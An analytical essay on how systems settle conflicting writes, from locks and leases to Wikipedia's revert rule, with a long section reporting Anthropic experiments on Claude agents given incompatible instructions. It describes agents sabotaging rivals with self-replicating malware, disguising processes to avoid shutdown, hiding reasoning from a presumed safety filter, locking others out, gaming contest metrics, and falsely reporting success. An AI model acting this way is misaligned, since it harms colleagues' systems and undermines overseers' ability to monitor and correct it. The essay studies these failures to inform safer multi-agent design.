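In groups of 80, agents on the two oldest models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by keeping to files they had mostly written themselves. Only Sonnet 5 combined relatively high sharing of files with a high merge rate, though Anthropic's summary of the chart describes sharing as low for every model.

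All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces, even when the agents merged more changes. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference. Avoiding shared files is a sensible way to prevent collisions, but it doesn't ensure that the pieces fit together.

A much larger team did well on a task that was easier to divide. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each had its own machine and its own branch of the project, and a lead agent was told to split up the work. The agents claimed tasks through a shared database that handled simultaneous writes with ordinary transactions. Transactions suited this job because recording a claim takes very little time and an agent can think before or afterwards. Cursor's agents had held their lock for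 much longer, on a file they all needed.

### The same methods with A and B

All these methods assume that the agents' tasks are compatible. Lyu and colleagues state explicitly that each agent must start from a state in which its task makes sense, whatever order the agents run in. When this condition isn't met, they call the failure "one of specification, not of concurrency".

The A-agent and the B-agent break the assumption in a subtle way. If each ran only once, either order would be acceptable to a database, and the second agent's value would stand. The trouble is that both have instructions to keep the field at their own value, so neither is ever finished. If both agents keep checking the field, the methods should give these results:

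| Method | What happens to the field |
|---|---|
| Two-phase locking | Each agent waits for the lock, sets its value and releases the lock, so A and B alternate |
| Optimistic control | Each agent reads the latest value and replaces it without any conflict, so A and B alternate |
| STORM | A and B alternate, because each agent can read the new value and write again |
| Separate copies | One copy has A and the other has B until someone merges them and has to choose |
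| Separate files for each agent | The agent in charge of the file sets the value, and the other can't do its job |
| CoAgent | The agent that comes later in the order gets its value |

Under two-phase locking, the first agent to lock a file would decide its contents if it never released the lock. STORM briefly reserves a file for an agent whose write it has just rejected, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. If one agent wanted the file to say A and another wanted it to say B, the reservation would give the first agent time to write A, but the second could change it back to B soon afterwards.

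CoAgent would stop the alternation, but it would mislead one of the agents. Suppose the B-agent comes second in the order and has set the field to B. If the A-agent writes A again, CoAgent records the change without applying it, because B comes later in the order. If the A-agent then checks the field, CoAgent shows it the value at the A-agent's place in the order, which is A. The A-agent would report that everything was fine while the server ran on B. With the order reversed, the server would run on A and the B-agent would be misled. If each check were a new session with a later place in the order, the two values would start alternating again.

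The second agent gets a notice that another agent has set a different value, so it could ask a person which value is right. The first agent gets no notice, because CoAgent notifies only agents later in the order.

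## Language-model agents given incompatible instructions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that put language-model agents in much the same position as the A-agent and the B-agent. Each run used three copies of one model, each working from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a backend, the server-side part of an app, written in the programming language Python. The researchers told one agent to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, without telling any of them about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

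Deploying a new version of a program on a server normally replaces the previous one, so the agent that deployed last had its version running. This is a last-writer-wins rule in which each deployment counts as a write. Anthropic doesn't describe the set-up in these terms, and probably nobody chose the rule, since an ordinary server works this way whenever several people have permission to update it.

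Unlike the A-agent's job, a migration can end. An agent could have deployed its version, checked that it worked, reported success and stopped. The edit war begins only if an agent checks again, finds its work gone and treats the migration as unfinished. Anthropic says only that the agents were told to migrate the backend, so they seem to have taken on defending the result themselves.

### How the conflict escalated

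Every model soon noticed that something was undoing its work and concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Other agents were replacing the backend, but each was only following its own instruction, not trying to obstruct the others.

The agents then began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others'. Like the agents with the job queue, they wrote small bots, in this case to keep shutting down rivals' programs. Some agents disguised their programs or disabled rivals' accounts. Anthropic calls some of the code "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

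Under last-writer-wins, an agent can gain by disabling its rivals. In the reaction-delay model, an agent's share of the time grows as its rivals respond more slowly, and a rival without a working account never responds. Suppose three equally fast agents share the server for four hours. If they only redeploy, each agent's version runs for about 80 minutes. If one agent locks out the other two after an hour, its version runs for 20 minutes of the first hour and all of the next three, or 200 minutes.

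Lockouts also change the settlement rule. While all three agents can deploy, the latest deployment stands. Once any of them can cancel the others' access, the first to do so wins for good, so the agents are in a race as well as a contest of persistence. One Mythos Preview agent considered this step and saw the problem with it. Revoking the others' access would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", it reasoned, but the alternative might be "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable". ("Prod" is the live system.)

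### Who won, who gave up and who made peace

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended, though some never settled. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution, which could simply mean standing down.

| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs still unsettled |
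| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by a lockout that later gave way to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some cases after a lockout |

Mythos 5 made peace in 98% of runs, or about 118 out of 120. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate in this scenario is between roughly 94% and 99.5%. Because all 120 runs repeated the same scenario, the result doesn't establish how often Mythos 5 makes peace in general.

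It also describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often managed a lockout before they resolved the conflict productively, and that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner. A company whose agent lost its access for an hour might not consider that run peaceful. But an agent that restores its rivals' access after locking them out is giving up a winning position, so these reversals are some of the better evidence that the agents cared about something besides their own migration.

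In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in notes and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and added, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.) An operator who finds such a note should still inspect the server. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail in realistic settings, found that the agents often reported success when they had failed, for example by claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

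There is also little reason to expect truces to hold when an agent gains by breaking them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces, invented supplier bids and ignored refunds while setting a record in a simulated vending business. The comparison is loose because Opus 5 is a different model from Mythos 5. But the vending agent was scored on its profit, while the Rust agent gained nothing from another hour of Rust.

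Training may matter more here than general ability. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, reports an earlier case in which Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a competitive version of the vending simulation. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. If training does matter more, a later model could easily be worse at making peace than an earlier one.

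### A contest to decide the language

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the conflict by holding a tournament. They measured how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase.

In its private reasoning during one of these runs, the Rust agent expected Rust to win the proposed contest and described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It then looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure because of who will win on it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the codebase without further trouble.

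The choice of measure could decide the winner before anyone ran a test. Rust programs tend to be fast and use little memory, so response time is a good measure for the Rust agent. Go programs compile quickly, so the Go agent would do better to propose the time it takes to build and deploy an update. If most of the company's programmers know TypeScript, ease of maintenance favours TypeScript. Once the agents agreed to a contest, their dispute was therefore about the measure instead of the server, and the Rust agent had thought further ahead about the measure than its rivals.

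A performance test is still a better way to choose a backend than last-writer-wins, because its result depends on the software. But the agents didn't have the authority to make the choice. One user had asked for Go, perhaps because the company's security team had approved only Go, and had never agreed to let a performance test decide. That user's agent abandoned the instruction in order to keep a deal with two other agents.

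Anthropic presents this as a drawback of autonomy, since agents that can settle their own disputes are harder for people to oversee. Anderson describes a related difficulty for developers, who want agents to avoid needless conflict without secretly colluding. The agents in the pricing games also reached truces quickly, and their customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Training a model to value truces could make it too willing to bargain away its user's instruction, particularly when a rival proposes the terms first.

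### A fight over a shared folder

A similar conflict had already happened by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on pre-release testing, describes Mythos 5 agents assigned to solve mathematics problems. Because of a fault in the launch software, some started in the same working folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to outside services.

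Many of these agents shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised the names of new processes, launched what they called "decoy" processes and wrote background scripts to shut down duplicates.

Anthropic calls such turf wars "very rare" and had observed only one, though it involved many agents. Anthropic found it through automated monitoring of most of its internal traffic. The system card classes turf wars as rarer than several other problems that each appeared in less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, but it gives no separate rate for turf wars.

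That is the wrong rate for judging the risk, because most of the monitored responses presumably came from agents that had a workspace to themselves and so had no other agent to fight. A more useful figure would be how often agents fight when they unexpectedly find themselves sharing a workspace. One incident isn't enough to estimate that, though fighting was common in this one.

This probably wasn't an edit war by the definition that emerged from the Wikipedia cases, because one agent could solve its mathematics problem without preventing another from solving a different one. Separate folders would have removed most of the conflict, and separate request limits the rest. In the migration experiment, agents with separate folders would have finished three backends, but which one to run would still have been undecided.

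Some agents also wrongly concluded that an automatic safety filter was scanning their reasoning and ending their processes when it found certain keywords, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". If they had been right, they would have been hiding their reasoning from a safety measure, which is arguably more worrying than the fight itself.

Anthropic wrote in its August post that a behaviour from real-world deployment inspired the migration experiment, but didn't identify the behaviour. This incident seems a likely candidate.

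### Why the agents fought

The migration agents may have fought because the last-writer-wins rule rewarded it, because they followed their instructions too literally, or because they wrongly believed the others were hostile.

The settlement rule was presumably the same for every model, so it can't explain why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and Opus 4.6 mostly didn't. It could still explain why every model got into a conflict at all. An agent that wanted its version running had to redeploy after each loss or stop the others from deploying. The best direct evidence is that the Mythos Preview agent worried about an infinite deploy war and considered force as a way out of the endless overwriting. But this evidence is one short extract that Anthropic chose from hundreds of runs.

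Anthropic puts more weight on literal-mindedness. A person who asks an agent to buy new shoes assumes they should fit and be affordable, but an agent can miss such unstated limits. Hardly anyone who asks for a backend in Go would want the agent to disable a colleague's account to get it. Anderson reads the experiment similarly. Anderson expects that as companies push their training harder, overeager agents will turn increasingly subtle mistakes into surprising conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative.

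This explanation fits the differences between models, which stopped at different points despite having the same task and the same kind of server. But it may be circular, because calling the agents that fought longest the most eager only restates the result unless someone measures eagerness separately.

The agents' belief that others were hostile clearly played some part in the conflict. Anthropic reports that agents stopped fighting when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't attacking them out of malice. But understanding a rival didn't always end the conflict. One Opus 4.6 agent worked out exactly what its rival wanted and used that knowledge to plan how to make its Rust backend pass for the TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

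The most plausible account combines these causes. The last-writer-wins rule meant agents had to keep overwriting, and the power to cancel accounts made lockouts attractive. The agents' belief that they faced hostility probably sped up the escalation. The models also differed in how soon they questioned whether the migration was still worth pursuing, which is closest to Anthropic's explanation. How much each cause contributed is unknown, because the published results compare models without changing anything else about the situation.

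### The missing comparisons

A few more versions of the experiment would help to separate the causes.

| Change | If the conflict mostly disappears |
|---|---|
| Give all three agents the same target language | Sharing a server isn't enough to start a conflict |
| Name one agent as the owner and reject the others' deployments | Last-writer-wins was keeping the conflict going |
| Tell the agents at the start that colleagues have different instructions | The belief in hostility was driving it |
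| Tell the agents to stop and ask if something undoes their work | They had read the original instruction too literally |
| Give one agent all three instructions | Dividing the instructions among separate agents was the problem |

None of these would be a perfect test. For example, an agent that learns about its colleagues also learns whom to attack, so the third change could make some models behave worse. But each would cost no more than the runs Anthropic has already done.

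No outside group appears to have repeated the migration experiment. The closest follow-up, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and includes a version of the last comparison in the table. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.

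These results make it less likely that the problem is specific to Claude, although two of the five researchers work at Anthropic and the work came out of its fellowship programme. They also support the idea that dividing users' wishes among agents is harmful in itself. A single agent told to migrate one backend to Rust, Go and TypeScript would see the contradiction and could ask about it before writing any code. However, the tasks in *Worse Together* were everyday ones, and overriding somebody's lunch order is much less serious than disabling their account.

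### Identical copies, administrator rights and nobody to ask

Security specialists who commented on the experiment weren't surprised by it. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. Anthropic designed the task so that at most one agent could succeed, so the interesting findings are how far the agents went and how they stopped. The maths agents showed that some of the same behaviour can appear when nobody intends a conflict.

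A more specific weakness is that the models are identical, so if one copy suspects sabotage, the other two probably will as well. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that identical agents acting at the same time without communicating have trouble both dividing up targets and settling on the same one.

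Similarity between agents can help too. Three copies of Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, possibly because each found the others' proposals reasonable. Martin's thousand agents, all running on one model, finished their proof, though they also had a common goal and several layers of safety controls. But similar agents can also fail together. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

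Mixed groups could therefore do better or worse. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents programming tasks with a protected test that no correct fix could pass, and found that different models on a team complemented each other in diagnosing the problem, escalating it and setting norms. But a truce needs everyone's consent. If three agents decided independently, a truce rate of 98% would mean that each agreed about 99.3% of the time. Replacing one with an agent that agrees only half the time would lower the rate to about 49%. Real agents influence each other, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a mixed group could be about as peaceful as its least peaceful member.

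The agents' administrator rights are easier to criticise. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher whom TechRadar also quotes, recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for their task and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. Migrating a backend doesn't require the power to cancel other accounts. Without that power, the agents couldn't have ended runs by lockout, and the worst behaviour would have been much harder.

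Fewer permissions wouldn't have ended the disagreement. All three agents needed permission to deploy, and with that alone an agent can overwrite a rival's version indefinitely. Some runs that ended by force might have gone unsettled instead. The maths agents probably needed no special rights to stop each other, since programs that run under one account can usually do so.

Three human engineers would probably find each other within the hour, or ask whoever was in charge of the server. The agents had not been introduced to one another at the start, and Anthropic describes no owner they could have asked. Fowler similarly says that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. Even with nobody to ask, an agent could still have stopped and left a message, which is less drastic than disabling an account. Many agents did ask for a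 person to intervene.

Later evidence suggests that a leader would help. When agents in *Worse Together* shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check for safety problems and more likely to ignore them or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably fix this, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. Those teams worked on common projects, so their leaders didn't have to overrule any agent's user. A leader in the migration experiment would have had to choose between Rust, Go and TypeScript, but no agent had the authority to do so.

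## Rules that reward neither speed nor persistence

The agents in the migration experiment shared a server on which each deployment replaced the one before. The operator of such a server could choose a different rule for settling conflicts. Wikipedia limits how often an editor may revert, Kubernetes records which program manages each field, and many databases reject a write based on an outdated read. A system can also charge for writes, draw lots or send the dispute to a person. Each of these rules weakens an incentive that timing rules create, but it also gives agents something new to exploit and adds overhead even when nobody disagrees.

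### Three reverts a day

Under Wikipedia's three-revert rule, an editor may make no more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. The edit warring policy counts any edit that undoes someone else's work, even in part, as a revert, and reverts of different passages count toward the same limit. Several reverts in a row count as one if nobody else edits in between. A first violation usually brings a 24-hour block.

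Suppose the same limit applied to the A-agent and the B-agent, each of which checks the file once a minute. The field contains B at nine o'clock. The A-agent changes it to A, and the B-agent changes it back twenty seconds later. After two more exchanges, both have used up their reverts, and B stays until the next morning. The field now changes six times a day instead of 2,880, but it contains A for only one minute a day instead of a third of the time, simply because B was there at the start. When both sides have the same number of reverts and respond promptly, the field ends up with the value it started with.

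An agent can stay within the limit by making its fourth revert just after the first one drops out of the 24-hour window. Under Wikipedia's policy, this usually still counts as edit warring, and nobody is entitled to three reverts a day. But Wikipedia doesn't detect violations automatically, so somebody has to notice them. A slow edit war never comes near the limit. Mathbot and FrescoBot, for example, made their 41 reverts over two and a half years.

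Recruiting an ally works better than waiting. If a third agent also wants A, that side has six reverts against the B-agent's three, and A now stands for nearly the whole day. Wikipedia tries to prevent this by counting reverts per person, so using a second account doesn't raise the limit. Genuine supporters are harder to deal with. The policy suggests leaving a necessary revert to another editor, whose unprompted revert would show consensus. The same revert can therefore show agreement or get around the rule, depending on whether somebody asked for it.

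Editors were testing these boundaries in early 2005, when the rule was a few months old. The Signpost's *Three-revert rule enforcement practices debated* (2005) reports that an account called Tigermoon, which other editors suspected belonged to a user named CheeseDreams, restored an edit for CheeseDreams and was blocked for a week. More accounts with similar names followed. Then a vandal appeared who also seemed to be CheeseDreams, until a check with a developer suggested that somebody was probably trying to frame her. When a rule counts reverts by person, an agent can try to evade it by using a new name, or try to get a rival blamed by misbehaving under a name that suggests the rival.

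In the same weeks, editors argued about whether to apply the rule literally. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wanted a fairly literal reading to keep enforcement simple, and called the rule "necessary and useful *even though* it also has some unfortunate negative side effects".

Changing identity doesn't always help an editor. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) examined edits made through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. Some Tor users broke the three-revert rule, but in most cases Wikipedia soon banned the addresses they were using. Overall, Tor users reverted others more often than comparable editors did, and their reverts were less likely to last.

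People have to do their own editing, but an operator can copy an agent in seconds. If each agent is allowed three reverts a day, *n* copies are allowed 3*n*. The A-agent's side needs only one more revert than the B-agent's to make the last change, so each side has a reason to add copies whenever the other does. With 480 copies on each side, the field would change 2,880 times a day without any agent breaking the rule.

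Copying an agent would not get around a limit on the field itself. If the system allowed six changes a day in total, 480 copies could make no more changes than one. But whoever made the sixth change would control the field's value for the rest of the day, so agents would again compete to make the last change before a deadline. Another option is to make new identities harder to establish. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) describes a rule that allowed only editors with over 500 edits and more than 30 days on the site to directly edit articles about the Russia-Ukraine war. A bot working at Wikipedia's normal limit of twenty edits a minute could make 500 edits in 25 minutes, so the waiting period would be the main obstacle, and an operator could get around it by preparing accounts in advance.

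Revert limits also hinder agents that only repair damage. A program that restores a server's correct settings may need to do so fifty times in a day. Wikipedia therefore exempts several kinds of revert, including those of obvious vandalism and clear copyright violations. A determined editor can try to claim any of these exemptions, which is presumably why being right is no defence under the policy.

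### An owner for every field

Naming an owner for the timeout field would make speed and repetition useless, as long as the system refuses everyone else. Kubernetes offers a weaker version of this rule. Suppose the B-agent has set the field through Server-Side Apply and the A-agent now tries to apply A. The system rejects the request, and the A-agent has three choices:

- It can leave the field out of its request and give up its claim.
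- It can change its own setting to B, in which case the two agents share ownership.
- It can repeat the request with force, which sets the field to A and makes the A-agent the owner.

Kubernetes advises controllers to force their changes through. If both agents treat the object as their own and do this, they still overwrite each other in turn, and the recorded owner changes each time.

An agent may not need force, because only apply requests can fail over an ownership conflict. An ordinary update to the same field goes through and makes the updater the new owner. Clients also supply their own field manager names, so an agent could use its rival's. This kind of ownership prevents accidents between programs that respect it.

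Red Hat's *Replicas conflict between rhacs-operator and horizontal autoscaler*, a bug report from February 2026, describes a conflict between two programs that both used ordinary updates. One installed and managed a security scanner, and the other, an autoscaler, adjusted the number of running copies to the workload. The autoscaler set the number to two, but the installer kept adding a third copy, which lasted a few seconds each time. The autoscaler recorded 6,525 corrections in a little over 27 hours, or one every 15 seconds. Whenever the investigator checked who owned the field for the number of copies, it was whichever program had written last. The only workaround was to switch the installer off. An earlier Red Hat bug report describes the same kind of conflict in a different product, where one program set the number of copies to two and the autoscaler set it to one.

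These conflicts can spread beyond the disputed field. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes an incident involving Flux, a program that keeps a cluster consistent with files people have written. The file specified many more copies of a service than the autoscaler did. Every time Flux raised the number, the cluster ran out of room and a third program added a machine. The autoscaler then lowered the number, leaving the new machine idle, and the third program removed it. This repeated at every check until the team had to treat it as a serious incident.

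Flux addressed this problem in an August 2026 release that lets operators list individual fields for it to ignore. Flux sets the number of copies when it creates the service, then leaves that number to the autoscaler while continuing to correct every other field. Earlier versions could only ignore a whole resource or stop correcting altogether, which left the other fields unprotected. The drawback of the new rule is that Flux won't apply later edits to the number in the file while the autoscaler controls the field.

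This works because a person decided that the autoscaler should own that number. If nobody decides, the first program to set a field is recorded as its owner. The rule then rewards speed, and an agent can gain by claiming every field it might need later.

Ownership can also block agents that don't disagree. In the earlier example, one agent had to add "mail" to a list of services and another had to add "web". By default, Kubernetes treats a list in a custom resource (a type of object that users define themselves) as a single item with one owner, so the web agent would get a conflict even though both entries belong on the list. A developer can prevent this by marking the list as a set, which lets agents own separate entries, but has to foresee the need. Handing over a field also takes care, because if a user removes the number of copies from a file before the autoscaler has claimed that field,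 the service may drop to one copy, the default.

A system that uses language-model agents has to enforce ownership, because in tests of the file-sharing system STORM, agents often ignored instructions to keep to their own files.

### Leases and numbered tokens

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a file, and a lease is a lock that expires. Without expiry, an agent that crashed while holding a lock would keep the others out permanently. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes the problem that expiry creates. An agent takes a lease and then stalls, perhaps because it is freeing up memory. The lease runs out and another agent takes over. When the stalled agent resumes, it writes to the file as if it still had the lease.

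A language-model agent can make this mistake without stalling, because its reasoning can easily take longer than the lease. The lease's timing may also be inaccurate. According to the documentation for etcd, a database that programs also use for locking, a lease depends on the clocks of both the lock service and its clients.

The usual solution is to number the leases:

1. The A-agent takes a one-minute lease and receives the number 7.
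2. It reasons for two minutes, and the lease expires.
3. The B-agent takes the next lease, receives the number 8 and writes B.
4. The A-agent sends its write with the number 7. The file server has already seen an 8, so it refuses.

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google used this method. Programmers only had to add one statement to take the lock, add another to check its number on the file server, and send that number with each write. The server can ask the lock service whether a number is still valid or compare it with the highest number it has seen. The comparison is simpler but leaves a small gap, because a late write numbered 7 can still get through before the first write numbered 8 arrives.

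Numbered tokens keep out an agent that has lost its lease, but the A-agent can take a new lease with the number 9 and write A legitimately. If a holder may renew its lease forever, the first agent to claim the field keeps it. Requiring the holder to give way whenever another agent is waiting makes the agents take turns. With one-hour leases, the field then changes 24 times a day instead of 2,880, but the server still runs on the wrong timeout half the time. An agent can also increase its share by adding copies of itself to the queue, or by sending constant requests so that it gets the lease first.

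A lock also restrains only the agents that request it, unless the file server blocks access for everyone else. Chubby's locks were advisory, so a program could change a file without holding its lock. Burrows chose this design because the locks often protected files on other services, which would have needed extensive changes to enforce the locks, and because administrators sometimes had to open a locked file to fix something.

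Even agents with a common goal have trouble with locks. The twenty agents at Cursor that slowed to the output of two or three also tried to take locks they already held. Lin reports that better prompting didn't help. Burrows intended Chubby's locks for jobs that last hours or days, such as choosing which server is in charge. A claim on a task fits that use better than a lock around every edit.

### Writing only if nothing has changed

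In a conditional write, an agent names the version it read, and the system accepts the write only if that version is still current. The A-agent and the B-agent would get these results if both had read version 7, which contains B:

| Step | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The A-agent writes A, if the version is still 7 | Accepted as version 8 |
| 2 | The B-agent writes B, if the version is still 7 | Rejected |
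| 3 | The B-agent reads version 8 and finds A | |
| 4 | The B-agent writes B, if the version is still 8 | Accepted as version 9 |

The rule stops the B-agent from overwriting a change it hasn't seen, but it doesn't limit how often the B-agent can overwrite changes it has seen. In the forum post *Error while updating ingress status (...) the object has been modified*, two copies of a program that routes web traffic were updating the same record, and Kubernetes rejected one copy's update with the message "please apply your changes to the latest version and try again". Trying again is good advice for two copies of one program, but it would keep the A-agent and the B-agent overwriting each other forever.

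Conditional writes also favour agents that take little time between reading and writing. If other agents change a file once a minute on average, the earlier formula for stale reads implies that a language-model agent that reasons for two minutes succeeds 13.5% of the time and needs about seven attempts, while a script that takes one second succeeds 98% of the time. The A-agent can avoid this problem by choosing its edit before it reads, because its goal is always A, but this doesn't work for agents whose edits depend on the file's contents.

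The B-agent could exploit the delay by making a trivial change, such as adding a space, every few seconds. Each change creates a new version and makes the other agents' reads out of date. STORM is more exposed to this than a simple version check is, because STORM rejects a write if any file the agent has read has changed. After a rejection, STORM gives the losing agent a short reservation so that it has time to try again, which would help.

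The content of a rejection also matters. Yang and colleagues compare a bare instruction to retry with an explanation of who changed what, which uses more resources but lets an agent adapt. STORM's rejections describe what has changed. A cooperative agent can use this information to fit its work around another agent's, but an agent with an incompatible instruction can use it to undo exactly the right lines.

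For cooperative agents, the drawbacks seem acceptable. Liu and colleagues raised the maximum number of STORM's worker agents from two to eight and found that the average share of tests passed rose from 71% to 87%. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the total running time stayed at about 13 hours. The gain can't be attributed to conditional writes alone, because a manager agent also divided up the files and reviewed the work. At Cursor, where agents of equal rank chose their own tasks, Lin found that conditional writes reduced delays but not the agents' confusion about who should do what.

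### Charging for writes or drawing lots

Charging for each write directly discourages persistence. But in the FlipIt game, a charge that multiplies both players' costs by ten only makes them write a tenth as often, so they still spend the same share of the resource's value on fighting.

A flat fee is more realistic and has a stranger effect. In the earlier example, one writer's cost per write was 0.01 hours of control and the other's was 0.02. Suppose the system adds a fee worth 0.08 hours, or just under five minutes of control. Putting the new costs of 0.09 and 0.10 into the equilibrium formulas gives these results:

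| | No fee | Fee of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per hour by the cheaper writer | 25 | 5 |
| Writes per hour by the dearer writer | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Cheaper writer's share of the time | 75% | 55% |
| Value spent on the writes themselves | 50% | 14% |
| Value paid in fees | 0 | 76% |

Control of the field passes between the two writers much less often, which helps anyone who relies on it. But the writers together now spend 90% of the resource's value, up from 50%, because the fee has made their costs nearly equal and the contest closer.

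Whether this is an improvement depends on where the fee goes. If the server's owner collects money and uses it for something worthwhile, the true waste has fallen from 50% to 14%. If the agents must instead solve a pointless puzzle or use up computing time, the waste has risen to 90% and moved from the shared file to the agents' own machines.

The minimum fee on Base probably deterred some arbitrage bots because they were trying to make money. But a bot with fixed rules will keep paying until its owner sees the bill, and an agent with a generous budget and an instruction to keep the field at A may treat the fee as part of the job. When a fee does change what agents do, it favours whoever has more to spend.

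Fees also apply to agents that don't disagree with anyone. These agents may respond by saving their changes for one large write, which gives their information more time to go out of date. The system could charge only for reverts, but then an agent could disguise a revert as an update by changing something else in the same write.

Drawing lots removes the reward for speed. The system collects requests for a fixed period and picks one at random, whereas a batch auction would pick the highest bid. With one draw a day between A and B, on average each stands half the time and the field changes every other day. Arriving a second earlier makes no difference unless the deadline falls within that second.

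An agent can still gain by entering a draw more than once, as blockchain bots do when they send duplicate transactions. The system therefore has to count requests by operator, which copies of an agent make difficult, as they do for a revert limit. It also has to refuse new draws during the day, or the losing agent will keep requesting them. When only one agent requests a change to the field, it still has to wait until the end of the period, even though there is no conflict to resolve.

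### Asking someone to decide

None of these rules depends on whether A or B is the better timeout. A person who knows what the server does can judge that, and so can an agent with the right information and authority. On Wikipedia, reviewers make this kind of judgment when they approve a bot, before it starts work. Once a conflict is under way, someone has to find out about it before they can judge it.

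Google Cloud's software reports a probable fight between controllers in its status messages if an object changes more than five times a minute. The Red Hat conflict would have triggered this report, with about four corrections a minute by the autoscaler and presumably as many by the installer, but the A-agent and the B-agent would not, with only two changes a minute between them. Google's guide gives the operator several options, such as changing one program's setting to match the other's or removing the field from one program's control. It describes no automatic pause, so the agents may keep fighting until somebody reads the message and intervenes.

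Agents can't be relied on to pause by themselves. Lin gave Cursor's agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, and they rarely used it. A system that refers disputes to a person should therefore stop the writes itself. It should lock only the disputed field, because locking the whole configuration file would hold up an agent that only needs to update a list further down.

While the field is locked, some value has to stand, and the choice affects who wants a dispute in the first place.

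| Value during the review | Who can gain from a dispute |
|---|---|
| The latest one | The agent that writes just before the lock |
| The one from before the dispute | The agent that wants no change |
| A neutral one, chosen beforehand | Neither the A-agent nor the B-agent |

Suppose a review takes three days and the latest value stands in the meantime. An agent that wants A can write A, report a conflict at once and keep A in place for three days, even if it expects to lose. If the earlier value stands instead, an agent that wants to keep B can object to every proposed change and delay each one by three days. An agent that benefits from delay also has a reason to send the reviewer a long and complicated case. Using a neutral value during the review removes these gains, but someone has to know a suitable one, such as a timeout that is safe for the server. Some disputes have no neutral choice.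 In the dispute over whether to write the backend in Rust, Go or TypeScript, for example, choosing another language would have required a fourth migration.

Wikipedia's administrators face this choice whenever they protect a page to stop an edit war. The edit warring policy links to "The Wrong Version", a humorous essay about the complaint that administrators always protect the wrong version. Some work can continue while a page is protected. On the articles about the war in Ukraine, newer editors could still propose changes on the discussion page, and editors could open a request for comment, which invites others to discuss a disputed passage. Administrators should normally stay out of disputes they are personally involved in, and the same requirement is sensible for an agent that acts as a judge.

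Reviewing every change takes a lot of work. Cursor tried an "integrator" agent that checked all changes before they went into the project, but it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, and the company removed it. At the system's peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, spending two minutes on each change would have required 34 reviewers. If only one change in a hundred led to a dispute, one reviewer could handle the disputes in 20 minutes of each hour.

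STORM's manager agent reviewed all the work, which was manageable with no more than eight workers. It accepted 81% of what it reviewed with up to four workers and 67% with up to eight, so its workload grew faster than the team's useful output. In both tests, the agents shared a goal. A judge between the A-agent and the B-agent would also have to deal with one-sided evidence. The Rust agent, for example, looked for a performance measure that would favor Rust.

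### The rules compared

| Rule | Incentive it weakens | New way to gain | Cost when nobody disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert limit | Persisting | Waiting out the window, recruiting allies, adding copies | Repairs stop at the limit |
| Ownership | Racing, persisting and overwriting, if the system refuses other writers | Forcing, using the owner's name, claiming fields early | Somebody has to assign and hand over fields |
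| Lease with numbered tokens | Overwriting after the lease has expired | Claiming first, renewing forever | Waiting for the holder |
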